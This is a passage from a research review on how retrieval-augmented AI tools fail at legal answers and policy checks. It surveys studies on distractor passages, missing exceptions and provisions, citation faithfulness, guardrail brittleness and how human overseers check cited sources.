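These checks measure faithfulness, which is whether the retrieved passages support an answer, rather than correctness, which is whether the answer is true. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) explains that the evaluation toolkit RAGAS scores faithfulness as the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved text supports. An answer with three of its four statements supported scores 0.75. An answer that restates Country B's act accurately would score 1 even though it is wrong about Country A. If a model instead ignored the act and correctly recalled from its training that Country A requires human review, its answer would score 0.

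Some researchers call a citation faithful only if the model relied on the source it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues found in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. A model can write an answer from memory and then attach a plausible source (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026). Unfaithful citations matter little to an overseer who only wants to know whether a claim is true, since a good source supports the claim wherever the model got it, but they matter more to a developer who replaces an outdated document and expects the tool's answers to change.

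### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

A legal answer can repeat its source accurately and still rely on the wrong authority. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) therefore called a correct answer "misgrounded" if it misinterpreted its source or cited one that did not apply, for instance because it came from the wrong jurisdiction. They counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations.

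"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested three tools on 202 questions. The tools came from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, companies that had promoted retrieval as a way to prevent hallucinations. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these are not error rates for everyday use. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often overall. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

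The researchers compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had listed, and assigned probable causes. An answer could have more than one:

| Probable cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |

When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI described a real case by another judge. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the case's embedding was close to the question's because one party was William Luther and the short court order contained the word "judge" nine times. In another answer, the tool presented a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. Similarity search is prone to this mistake because a court that overrules a rule has to discuss it.

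Better retrieval would not have corrected most of Westlaw's errors. Its tool often found relevant passages but misread them, for example by attributing a defendant's statement to the court.

The percentages are out of date, because the tests ran from March to May 2024 and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers finished testing the first. However, sources that don't apply were still causing errors in 2026.

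### Better retrieval without better answers

Mathur and colleagues tested whether a better retriever would improve their system's answers to questions about AI policy. They fine-tuned its retriever, ColBERTv2, in three ways and compared the results on 50 queries with labelled passages. One measure was mean reciprocal rank, which gives each query 1 point if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the points. The best version raised this average from 0.642 to 0.748.

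They then scored answers to 300 questions drawn from expert commentary on AI policy. The language model was Mistral-7B, a small open model, either in its original form or after further training on people's preferences between pairs of answers:

| Retriever | Language model | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mistral | 0.581 |
| Original | Mistral | 0.605 |
| Fine-tuned | Mistral | 0.580 |
| Original | Mistral with preference training | 0.601 |
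| Fine-tuned | Mistral with preference training | 0.559 |
| None | GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |

Mistral did no better with the fine-tuned retriever than with no retrieval. One likely reason is that mean reciprocal rank depends only on the first relevant passage, while Mistral received the top 20. The original retriever's top 20 included 58.5% of the relevant passages, while the top 20 from the version with the best mean reciprocal rank included only 48.4%. That comparison somewhat favours the original, because annotators had labelled only passages from its top 50.

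The drop from 0.605 to 0.580 could easily be chance. If each answer were scored as right or wrong, a score near 0.6 on 300 questions would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The experiment therefore shows no visible improvement from better retrieval, but it doesn't show that better retrieval made the answers worse. Faithfulness didn't predict accuracy either. On a separate set of questions, preference training raised faithfulness from 0.78 to 0.80, while accuracy with the original retriever stayed about the same.

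GPT-5.4 did much better without any documents, but an answer from memory gives an overseer no source to check.

Some of the system's errors occurred because the collection lacked the right document. For example, it did not include the US defence authorisation act for 2026, so for a question about which section of that act creates AI research institutes, the retriever returned acts from earlier years. Mistral sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law. Preference training stopped this error. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information, found that models gave more harmful answers when given only outdated passages than when given nothing relevant.

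Another question was how South Korea's public sector was expected to speed up AI adoption. The collection had nothing on this, and the retriever returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia. The language model then described their contents as South Korean policy. In similar cases, it identified the passages as coming from other countries, so the failure was not inevitable.

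A question about Virginia retrieved a bill from West Virginia. The index stored each segment with its document's name, issuing authority and date, so a filter on the issuing authority would have excluded the bill.

### How distractors change a model's answer

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of error under controlled conditions. Each of their 959 multiple-choice questions comes with three short statements. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, one statement would give the correct figure, another would truthfully give the figure for 2016, and the third would falsely present the 2016 figure as the 2015 one. Six open-weight models answered the questions and could also choose "insufficient information".

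On questions a model had answered correctly without help, it switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases when given only a true statement about the wrong time, place or entity, and in 75.4% when given only a false statement. When the model also received the correct statement, these rates fell to 0.9% and 21.0%.

A distractor with an explicit scope therefore does little harm when the right passage is also retrieved, so finding the right passage matters more than removing every wrong one. Country B's paragraph is probably more dangerous than the test's out-of-scope statements. It names no country, so a model may mistake it for a statement about Country A, which would make it similar to the test's false statements. The test also used questions the models could already answer, whereas people often use retrieval for questions a model can't answer alone.

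Telling models to use only applicable text roughly halved the errors from out-of-scope statements, but mainly by making the models abstain more often, and it lowered accuracy even when the correct statement was present. In a separate task, the models correctly labelled only 62.4% of the out-of-scope statements. When they did, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time.

Full passages can mislead a model even when the right one is beside them. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, asked models to answer from a single irrelevant passage or reply that it contained no answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as

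$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{no response}\mid q,p)$$

where *q* is the question and *p* the passage. A score of 0.9 means that the model has a 90% chance of answering when it should decline. Adding a passage that scored above 0.8 to the correct passage lowered accuracy on web questions by about 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest they tested, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. A passage that scored below 0.2 cost it only one point.

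The irrelevant passages that the retriever ranked highest tended to be the most distracting, and adding a reranker made the irrelevant results near the top even more distracting. Apparently, the irrelevant passages that a reranker ranks highly are also likely to mislead a language model. A reranker may still improve answers overall by finding more of the right passages, but its remaining mistakes are harder to notice.

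Stronger models do not reliably resist distractors better. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models, with these results for two of them on two sets of questions:

| Model | MultihopRAG, clean | With distractor | SealQA, clean | With distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 33.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 72.4 | 60.4 | 37.6 |

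Each model was robust on one set and fragile on the other, so a developer can't infer robustness from a model's general ability or from a single test. A language model wrote these distractors for each question, which may make them more harmful than ordinary search results. None of these experiments measured how the leading models of late 2026 respond to distractors. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only to help prepare and screen their questions.

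When the right passage is missing, a model should usually abstain. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When none of the passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. According to Setiawan, this happens because the instruction makes a model check whether the text is sufficient, but not whether it is correct.

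*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it, even an incorrect one. The definition has to allow incorrect answers because the correct answer isn't available when a tool is in use. Country B's paragraph could therefore count as sufficient if nothing in it showed where it came from.

Developers may try to filter out distractors before the model reads them, but partial filtering can achieve little. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, hid one correct passage in very long inputs and varied the share of "hard" distractors, meaning passages on the right topic without the answer. In one test, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of hard distractors. Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. In long inputs, the attention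 on the correct passage, relative to its level without hard distractors, is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha(p)}{\alpha(0)}\approx\frac{1}{1+p\,(e^{\Delta}-1)}$$

where *p* is the share of hard distractors and *Δ* measures how much more strongly they attract attention than easy ones do. If *Δ* is 4, a share of 10% reduces attention on the correct passage to 16% of its original level, and a share of 100% reduces it to 2%. Removing half of the hard distractors from an input full of them would raise it only to about 4%. These inputs had up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), so the numbers may not apply to a tool that passes on only five passages.

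### True claims marked as unsupported

A tool can also reject a true claim. Suppose an AI assistant correctly advises that employers in Country A must have a human review automated rejections. If the search again ranks Country A's statute ninth, a checker that reads only the top five passages will find no support for the advice. An overseer who relies on the checker might then delete the advice.

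Differences in wording make this more likely. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that searches for scientific evidence failed mainly when a claim used synonyms absent from the source. Systems also often answered "not enough evidence" when a claim paraphrased a scientific finding informally. An AI assistant that explains a statute in plain language creates the same difficulty for a checker.

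A checker can also miss support it has already retrieved. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran 293 claims through a fact-checking system built on a model with 9 billion parameters. They first used collections so small that almost any search would succeed. The system marked 34 claims "not enough information" although the reference evidence settled them, and it had retrieved all of that evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model abstained, and in the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the system's validation rules then overturned.

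One of the rules accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the model has also marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. This is a sensible protection against ungrounded approval, but the rules together lowered accuracy on a set of real-world claims by six points, to 65.0%. Some of the overturned verdicts were wrong, though. For example, the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted a false claim about Labor Day, but the model entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules changed this to "not enough information", which is still wrong but safer than approving the claim.

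When the system had to search full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More elaborate search procedures did not restore it. Missed evidence is therefore probably the larger problem in a collection of realistic size, but improving only the search would leave the checker's own errors in place.

A checker should at least distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. The fact-checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) allow a verdict of "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim, and require "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't address it. According to the paper, a model without this rule confuses the two and reports too many claims as false. The rule would not help with Country B's act, which explicitly allows what the correct advice forbids. A checker that did not identify the act as foreign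 would follow the rule and mark the advice as refuted.

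## What mismatched passages do to policy checks

One good passage is often enough to answer a question about the law, but a policy check needs every provision that governs the case: the rule, the definitions of its terms, its exceptions and any limits on those exceptions. If one is missing, the verdict can be wrong even when every retrieved passage is relevant, in force and from the right country.

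The chance of finding every necessary provision falls quickly as the number of provisions grows. If a search finds each one 80% of the time, and its misses are independent, it finds all the provisions only 41% of the time when four are needed.

### One missing provision, two kinds of error

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example rejects a job applicant by automated score alone. Section 9 of Country A's statute requires human review, but Section 31 exempts the bodies listed in Schedule 2, including the hospital. A tool that searches for rules about rejecting applicants by score finds Section 9 but misses Section 31, which doesn't mention decisions or scores. The tool therefore wrongly reports a violation.

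Suppose the statute also has a Section 44, which limits the exemption to decisions about medical treatment. In that case the hospital has broken the law, but a tool that finds everything except Section 44 will clear the hospital.

| Provisions the tool finds | Its verdict | Correct if there is no Section 44? | Correct if there is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9 | Violation | No | Yes |
| Sections 9 and 31, Schedule 2 | No violation | Yes | No |
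| Sections 9, 31 and 44, Schedule 2 | Violation | – | Yes |

In the last column, the search that finds only Section 9 leads to the right verdict by luck, and a better search leads to the wrong one. Verdicts can therefore get worse as a search improves, until it finds all the relevant provisions. A correct verdict doesn't prove that the tool found the provisions that justify it.

A false report of a violation will often be discovered, because the hospital has a reason to object. Only the applicant has the same reason to challenge a false clearance, and the applicant may not know about the check. Developers could prevent false clearances by flagging every case, but that would make the tool useless. For this reason, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether language models notice that a clause is no longer in force, scores each model by its rate of catches minus its rate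 of false alarms.

### Provisions that share few words with the case

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from South Korean fire-safety law. Someone asked the national fire agency whether an open-air corridor counted towards the floor area used to classify a storey as a "windowless floor", which needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. The decree that defines a windowless floor closely resembles the question, so a search finds it easily. But that decree takes its method of measuring floor area from a second decree, under the Building Act. The second decree measures from the centre lines of the walls and doesn't mention windowless floors. Chae and colleagues use the term "statutory retrieval gap" for cases like this, where the provision with the answer is far from the question in embedding space but a chain of citations leads to it.

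Identical rules can also have different effects when their definitions differ. Chung and colleagues imagine two regulations that both forbid an operator to interrupt its service. One covers critical infrastructure and counts any outage longer than 5 minutes as an interruption, while the other covers less critical services and sets the limit at 15 minutes. A 12-minute outage would violate only the first.

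The complete set of passages can also change with the date. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) lists what an official needs to decide whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise: one article of an act, four articles of a decree and an annex. Decisions for dates up to March 2018 also need a transitional clause from 2014, and decisions from September 2025 need a different one.

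The same paper tested a search program on 12 years of a second statute, where each decision needed two provisions. When the program followed references between the versions in force at the time, it found both provisions for every year. It found a quarter of what it needed when it followed references between current versions, and half when it selected by date without following references. The date used must be the one on which a rule takes effect. US Revenue Procedures, which set out tax rules, are published in the autumn and apply to the following year, so the latest one published before a given day can be the wrong one.

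### How often a search finds the whole set

Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, measured complete retrieval directly. They split documents from four collections into single facts and had a language model write questions that each needed between one and four of these facts. If several passages stated the same fact, any of them counted as correct. The table shows the top ten results of the largest encoder in the Qwen3 family:

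| Collection | Average cosine between passages | Share of necessary passages found | Questions with everything found | Four-fact questions with everything found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | 93.6% | 88.7% | 66.4% |
| US patents | 0.29 | 84.1% | 63.1% | 27.9% |
| Company reports | 0.35 | 72.9% | 47.4% | 8.5% |
| US Code | 0.41 | 67.2% | 41.5% | 5.0% |

The search found two-thirds of the necessary passages in the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, but it found all the passages needed for only 41.5% of questions. A developer who looked only at the first figure would overestimate how many verdicts the tool could support.

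Complete retrieval was rarer in collections whose passages were more alike. Cho and Lee suggest that near-copies fill the top ten and leave no room for the other facts. Four collections are too few to establish this, especially as they also differ in subject and style. How often facts were repeated was less closely related to the results, probably because a repeated fact gives the search more than one chance to find it.

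The 5% is not an estimate of how often a real policy check would succeed. The model wrote its questions from facts sampled from the collection, and Cho and Lee acknowledge that some of the longer questions read like lists. Human reviewers also rejected 12 of 120 questions that had passed the automatic filter. A citation usually links a rule and its exception, so a program can follow it from one to the other, but these questions have no such link. Without that link, similarity search could do just as badly on rules and their exceptions.

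Research on compliance questions has mostly avoided this problem. Its main dataset, ObliQA, comes from *RIRAG* (2024) and uses 40 documents from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own rulebooks. A language model received passages containing obligations and wrote questions a compliance officer might ask about them. The dataset has 27,869 questions, according to *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (2025), which combined word matching with embeddings to search the rulebooks.

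Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report the most recent results. BM25 found 67.8% of the correct passages in its top ten, the best general encoder 75.8%, and their own combination of BM25 and a specially trained legal encoder 77.4%. However, their evaluation had only about 1.2 correct passages per question, so these figures are little evidence of how well these methods find a rule together with its exceptions. The published training and test sets shared source documents, which would have inflated the scores. Fixing this meant discarding 989 question–passage pairs from questions that needed several passages, the kind of question most like a policy check.

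The standard score for ObliQA answers, called RePASs, has a similar weakness. It is

$$\text{RePASs}=\frac{E-C+O+1}{3}$$

where *E* measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer, *C* how much they contradict it, and *O* the share of obligations in those passages that the answer covers. An exception that the search missed is not among the passages, so leaving it out cannot lower the score. Deußer and colleagues also scored a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that answered without any passages. It got 0.657, compared with 0.668 when it had them, although its answers cited nothing and misstated obligations. Vague answers did well because they contradicted little. Only *O* clearly separated the two conditions, at 0.169 without passages and 0.301 with them, and even the higher figure means that the answers covered less than a third of the obligations in front of the model.

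### Following references between provisions

A tool can look for missing provisions by following the citations in the ones it has found. Chung and colleagues' system, GraphCompliance, first converts a regulation into a network of requirements. Each entry records whom the requirement binds, when it applies, what it demands and in what context, and links to its parent clause and the provisions it cites. The system also converts the case into a network of actors and events. A dense search selects up to 30 requirements, a reranker keeps ten, and the system adds the provisions linked to those ten. A trained model then compares every requirement with the case, and the highest score decides the verdict.

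Chung and colleagues tested it on three tasks. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing:

| Method | UK laws that implement EU directives | Disclosures in privacy policies | Conflicting contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense search and reranking, then GPT-5 | 0.744 | 0.612 | 0.698 |
| GraphCompliance without linked provisions | 0.761 | 0.648 | 0.756 |
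| GraphCompliance | 0.802 | 0.682 | 0.793 |

Adding linked provisions accounts for 0.034 to 0.041 of the improvement. Part of the rest may come from GraphCompliance's training on labelled examples of each task, since GPT-5 had only one example in its instructions. None of the tasks involves judging whether someone's conduct broke a rule, so the evidence for policy checks is indirect.

Missing provisions were also not the main problem in the privacy task. GraphCompliance failed to recognise 44 required disclosures in the development data, but it had already retrieved a matching requirement for 43 of them. In the contract task, retrieving 20 requirements instead of 10 lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.723.

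Chae and colleagues use citations to change the ranking instead. Each of the first results passes part of its similarity score to the provisions it cites. The method reduces this bonus for results that cite many provisions and for provisions that many others cite, such as the first article of an act. A provision's new score is

$$S'(n)=S(n)+\beta\,B(n)\,\big(1-S(n)\big)$$

where *S* is its similarity score, *B* the bonus and *β* a setting. If *βB* is 0.3, a provision at 0.40 rises to 0.58, while one at 0.90 rises only to 0.93. Provisions unlike the question therefore gain most.

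The researchers tested this on 876 questions that the public had sent to the fire agency, using the provisions cited in the official replies as the answer key. The share of necessary provisions in the top ten results rose from 48.7% to 53.3% with a small Qwen3 encoder, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with BGE-M3. The questions needed an average of 1.5 provisions, so many of them had no second provision to find by following citations. Even with these gains, the search missed nearly half of the provisions the officials had cited.

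A missing provision does less harm if the model declines to answer without it. Chae and colleagues wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each needed two linked provisions. When they withheld the second provision, the correct choice was that the question could not be answered. GPT-4o chose this option 72% of the time, and four open-weight models chose it between 43% and 54% of the time. Further training on legal text made two of these models more accurate when they had both provisions but less likely to abstain when one was missing. Newer models may abstain more often, but developers should test this, since a model specialised in law could give more convincing answers while being less likely to abstain when it lacks a provision.

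Cross-references matter in commercial compliance work too. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that looks for gaps between a financial institution's internal policies and three sets of financial regulation. It reranks provisions partly by how closely citations connect them. Without this step, its F1 score for detecting gaps fell from 87.7 to 83.1 out of 100. F1 combines the share of real gaps found with the share of reported gaps that are real. The system's output reflected the source text with 97.1% accuracy for provisions without cross-references and 84.6% for those with three or more. Of the 17 complete gaps it missed, 29% involved chains of references and 35% involved obligations that the regulation only implied, which no citation would reveal.

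Some citations are wrong. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) recounts a US Supreme Court case about a gambling statute that referred to rules on tax reporting and withholding but cited a chapter on wagering taxes. A program that followed the citation would fetch the wrong chapter. Following references also brings in many provisions that a decision doesn't need. In the Korean study of company size, only about 36% of the provisions the program gathered were on the list of required ones.

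Experts can also miss provisions, so an official list, like a benchmark's answer key, can be incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) compared an AI system's survey of state statutes with a compilation by the US Department of Labor. Of the 181 provisions that the system seemed to have included by mistake, 135 were correct and the department had missed them.

### Checking what AI models write

Similar past cases can improve a check when local practice sets the standard. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for replies that a language model drafts to Stanford Health Care patients. A second model checks each draft for errors and labels them using a set of 59 codes, which covers errors such as a missed escalation of care. In the enhanced version, this second model also receives up to five similar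 past messages with the replies that clinicians sent. The search narrows the archive by physician, department and specialty before ranking messages by similarity.

A physician reviewed the results of 56 searches and judged about 86% of the retrieved examples helpful. The physician's ranking of the examples also agreed closely with the similarity ranking (correlation 0.77). Embedding similarity was therefore a good proxy for expert relevance here, probably because the filters had already removed examples from other settings.

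The past replies made the checker considerably better. On 100 drafts that a physician had labelled, it chose exactly the same error codes as the physician for 50, compared with 33 without the past replies. It found 58% of the errors the physician had marked, up from 29%, and 44% of its own labels were correct, up from 23%. Its F1 score rose from 0.256 to 0.500 (here on a scale from 0 to 1).

The checker was still far from replacing the clinician. The physician found errors in 57 of the drafts, while the checker flagged 36 with the past replies and 43 without them. The version with past replies was better, but it missed at least 21 faulty drafts. The checker was particularly weak at catching breaches of clinic procedure. Chen and colleagues note that staff often know these procedures without anyone having written them down, so a search of policy documents wouldn't find them either.

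A checker can also limit the damage from a failed search by declining to give a verdict. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a tool that checks spoken legal and clinical claims and can answer "not covered". On 141 test claims, the tool made 5 serious errors, such as calling a true claim false, while the same model without retrieval made 20. The tool wrongly answered "not covered" for 23 claims, 13 of them after the search had missed the relevant passage. These failures were fairly safe because the tool had no passage that seemed to settle the claim. In the hospital case, Section 9 does seem to settle the question, so a tool that missed the exemption would probably give a confident verdict.

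Retrieved text can disturb a check even if it contains no misleading rule. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied guardrails, models that label a request or a reply as safe or unsafe, by adding harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful requests. Roughly one verdict in ten changed, mostly from correct to wrong. A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes, and random passages had a similar effect.

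Most changes to the verdicts on harmless requests were corrections. The researchers think that neutral, informative text may push a guardrail towards "safe" whatever the request. Telling the guardrails to ignore the passages helped only a little, as did letting one of them reason for longer. The passages were background for answering the request, so the study doesn't show how guardrails respond to retrieved rules. It does give developers a reason to leave out text that isn't needed for the verdict when they run a safety check.

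### Giving the model the whole policy

Models that accept long inputs offer a way around the search: they can read the entire policy, exceptions included. For a short policy this does solve the retrieval problem, but the model still has to apply what it has read. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model had to list every rule that the conversation violated. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list:

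| Policy | Average number of rules | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions, in invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 12.1% |

Length can't explain these results, because the longest inputs had fewer than 6,000 tokens. The test is strict, however. If mistakes on different rules were independent, 96% accuracy on individual rules would produce an exact list about 52% of the time for 16 rules and 31% for 29. Much of the drop between the first two rows could therefore come from the number of rules alone. An overseer who only needs to know whether a conversation violated any rule has an easier task.

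The mistakes resemble those of a similarity search. GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a rule to words in the conversation without checking who had said them or whether the speaker had denied them. Models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though other details ruled the exception out. A model with the full policy can still select the wrong provision because its wording seems to fit.

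For policies with exceptions, GPT-5.5 did much better when it judged one rule at a time and the researchers had already organised the relevant parts of the policy for it. Collecting the provisions relevant to each rule is therefore useful even when the whole policy fits in the input, though it requires a separate check for every rule. On a smaller sample of these policies, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 33.3% to 41.1% when it worked through the policy as an agent.

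Language models wrote the conversations and policies and labeled which rules each conversation violated. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed, so some apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. Models released since GPT-5.5 may also do better. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a model will apply a policy correctly just because it has read all of it.

This approach does not work for larger collections. The Abu Dhabi rulebooks behind ObliQA contain 640,000 words, or roughly 850,000 tokens, which would nearly fill the input of a model that accepts a million. Checking 10,000 messages a day against them would require processing about 8.5 billion tokens a day, although storing the model's intermediate results could reduce the computation. One task that Chung and colleagues used draws on 52,515 UK laws, far too many for any single input. Also, most provisions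 in a long policy cover related subjects but do not govern the case, and Gao and colleagues found that even a small share of such distractors causes much of the drop in performance on long inputs.

A developer can combine the two methods by selecting the acts in force in the right country on the right date and having the model read them in full. This would protect against missing an exception elsewhere in the same act. The tool would still have to follow references to texts it had not selected, because in the question about the windowless floor, the definition of floor area was in a decree under a different act.

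## What mismatched passages do to human overseers

Organisations often rely on a human overseer to catch a retrieval tool's errors. To reject a distractor, the overseer has to open it and know enough to see what is wrong with it. Some errors are omissions, so there is no passage to reject. In the hospital case, the tool found Section 9, which is in force, but missed the exemption in Section 31. An overseer could read Section 9 carefully and still approve the wrong verdict, unless they realised that another provision was missing.

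An overseer therefore has to open the passage, know enough to judge it, and notice when something better is missing. Noticing a gap is probably the hardest of these, because a ranked list does not show what it left out. It is also the one researchers have tested least.

### Whether people open the passages

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with no citations, one or five. The citations were either web pages that a search had found for that answer or random pages from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

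The paper concludes that even random citations raise trust, but the evidence for this is thin. In its regression, a valid citation adds 0.39 points and a random one about 0.13. Individual ratings varied by more than two points, so a difference of 0.13 could easily be chance. The effect of valid citations is clearer, and it appeared even though participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any. "Checking" meant holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address, so participants may not have read the source even when they checked.

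People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so the result does not prove that checking lowers trust. Participants who checked a random citation did not become noticeably more suspicious of later answers.

People also rarely checked references when their only task was to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. The sample is tiny, and mouse movements do not capture everything a person reads.

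People seem to open evidence documents much more often when the text is inside the tool. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowd workers eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Sixty-four percent of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Earlier studies that linked to outside pages found click rates of about 10% to 28%. The tasks differed, so easier access may not explain the whole difference.

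Explanations had the opposite effect. Among participants who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in two groups that also received a written explanation. Warren and colleagues randomly assigned people to these groups, so this comparison is more reliable than the one with earlier studies. If a tool summarises its evidence, fewer people will probably read the evidence itself.

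### Whether people can judge what they read

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people do read the passages. They had 162 members of the public check 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked closest to the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

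| Support | Average time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. Retrieved paragraphs made checking faster, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. But participants with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers and missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy hides this because 70% of the answers were correct, so a person who accepted everything would have scored 70%.

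The experiment may overstate the danger of explanations, because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including wrong ones, and told participants that a different AI would check the answer. The model sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. Explanations did not make people more likely to accept wrong verdicts in the study by Warren and colleagues, where the explanations quoted the evidence and participants could open the documents to compare.

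The benefit of retrieved paragraphs does not contradict the finding that citations raise trust. Irons and colleagues excluded people who did not open enough of the supporting text, so their results describe people who read it. Most of Ding and colleagues' participants saw only a number beside the answer. The same passage could help a careful overseer find an error but reassure one who never opens it.

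The paragraphs were also easier to judge than most legal passages. They always came from the right article, and a typical wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Canada. Participants therefore had to check only whether an answer was faithful to the text, not whether it was the right text. A distractor like Country B's act would have passed this check.

When people cannot identify a source, they look for other signs of quality. Warren and colleagues hid the names of their sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still found it hard to trust fully. They tried to guess its source from its format, its language and, most often, its use of statistics. The numbered sections and formal legal wording of a foreign statute might reassure a reviewer in the same way.

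The participants in these four studies were all lay people or students. Specialists should be better at recognising a foreign or repealed rule, but their expertise does not guarantee that they will check for one. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) reports that clinicians trusted a medical prediction system unconditionally, even where the research team knew that some of its predictions were wrong, but this is an anecdote with no count of how many clinicians did so. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs (networks of facts) could trust wrong AI answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams accompanied them.

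An overseer's expertise may also not cover the case at hand. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an unfamiliar language. An employment lawyer checking another country's law is in a similar position.

The percentages from the lay studies are therefore poor estimates for lawyers or auditors. The effect of easy access to the text is more likely to hold for them, because they are short of time too. Professional duty does not ensure that they open their sources. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing AI-written documents with invented citations, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) recount in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*.

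### Noticing what is missing

The best-known evidence about gaps comes from experts. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), Blair and Maron studied lawyers searching about 40,000 documents gathered for a lawsuit. The lawyers believed their searches would find about 75% of the relevant documents, but the searches found about 20%.

These lawyers were qualified to judge every document they read, but their expertise gave them no information about the documents they had not seen. The 20% figure can't be used to estimate how modern retrieval performs. The overconfidence is more likely to persist, because a modern list of results contains no more information about what it omits.

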